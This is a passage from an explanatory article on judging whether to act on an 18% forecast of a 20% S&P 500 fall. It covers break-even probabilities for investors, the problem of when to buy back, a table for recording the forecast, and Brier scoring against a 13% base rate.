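Some investors should act at lower probabilities because they would lose more in a crash than the fall in share prices. Suppose a pension fund would have to sell shares at the bottom to pay pensions, at an extra cost of 15 points. A correct warning then saves it 40 points, and its break-even probability is 15%, so an 18% forecast would justify selling. Selling some of the shares is often more sensible than selling all of them, since both the cost of a false alarm and the saving shrink in proportion.

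These calculations leave out the problem of when to buy back. Phillips's article appeared when the S&P 500 was up about 9% for the year, or roughly 7,460. Someone who sold then missed a 5% rise to the October record, and on 4 December could have bought back about 2% below the selling price. Someone who sold at the close on 20 November and bought back on 4 December paid 5.6% more than the selling price.

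### Recording and scoring the forecast

The forecaster should publish the forecast before the next trading day, with everything that someone else would need to score it.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date of forecast | 4 December 2026, after the close |
| Main event | S&P 500 closes at least 20% below its highest close since 4 December 2026 |
| Second event | S&P 500 closes at least 20% below its highest close on record |
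| Deadline | Close on 3 December 2027 |
| Data | Official daily closes, nominal, without dividends, no rounding |
| Probabilities | 18% for the main event, 25% for the second |
| Rival forecast | The base rate of 13% for the main event |
| Inputs | CAPE of about 38, likelihood ratio of 1.44 for valuation and 1 for correlation |

Recording the inputs lets a reviewer see which part of the reasoning failed. If the forecaster later decides that the normal CAPE has changed, they should keep the old entry and add a new, dated one below it. The probability also changes as time passes. If no crash has come after six months, the chance of one in the remaining six is about 9%, assuming that the risk was spread evenly over the year.

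In December 2027, the 18% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.672 if the crash came and 0.032 if it didn't, while the 13% base rate will score 0.757 or 0.017. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster will beat the base rate only if there is a crash, which the forecaster thinks unlikely. By the sample-size formula in NIST's handbook, it would take about 307 separate years with the signal on to distinguish a true risk of 18% from one of 13%.

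Making the same forecast every year for many national markets and industries would produce evidence faster, as long as the forecaster groups the scores by year.
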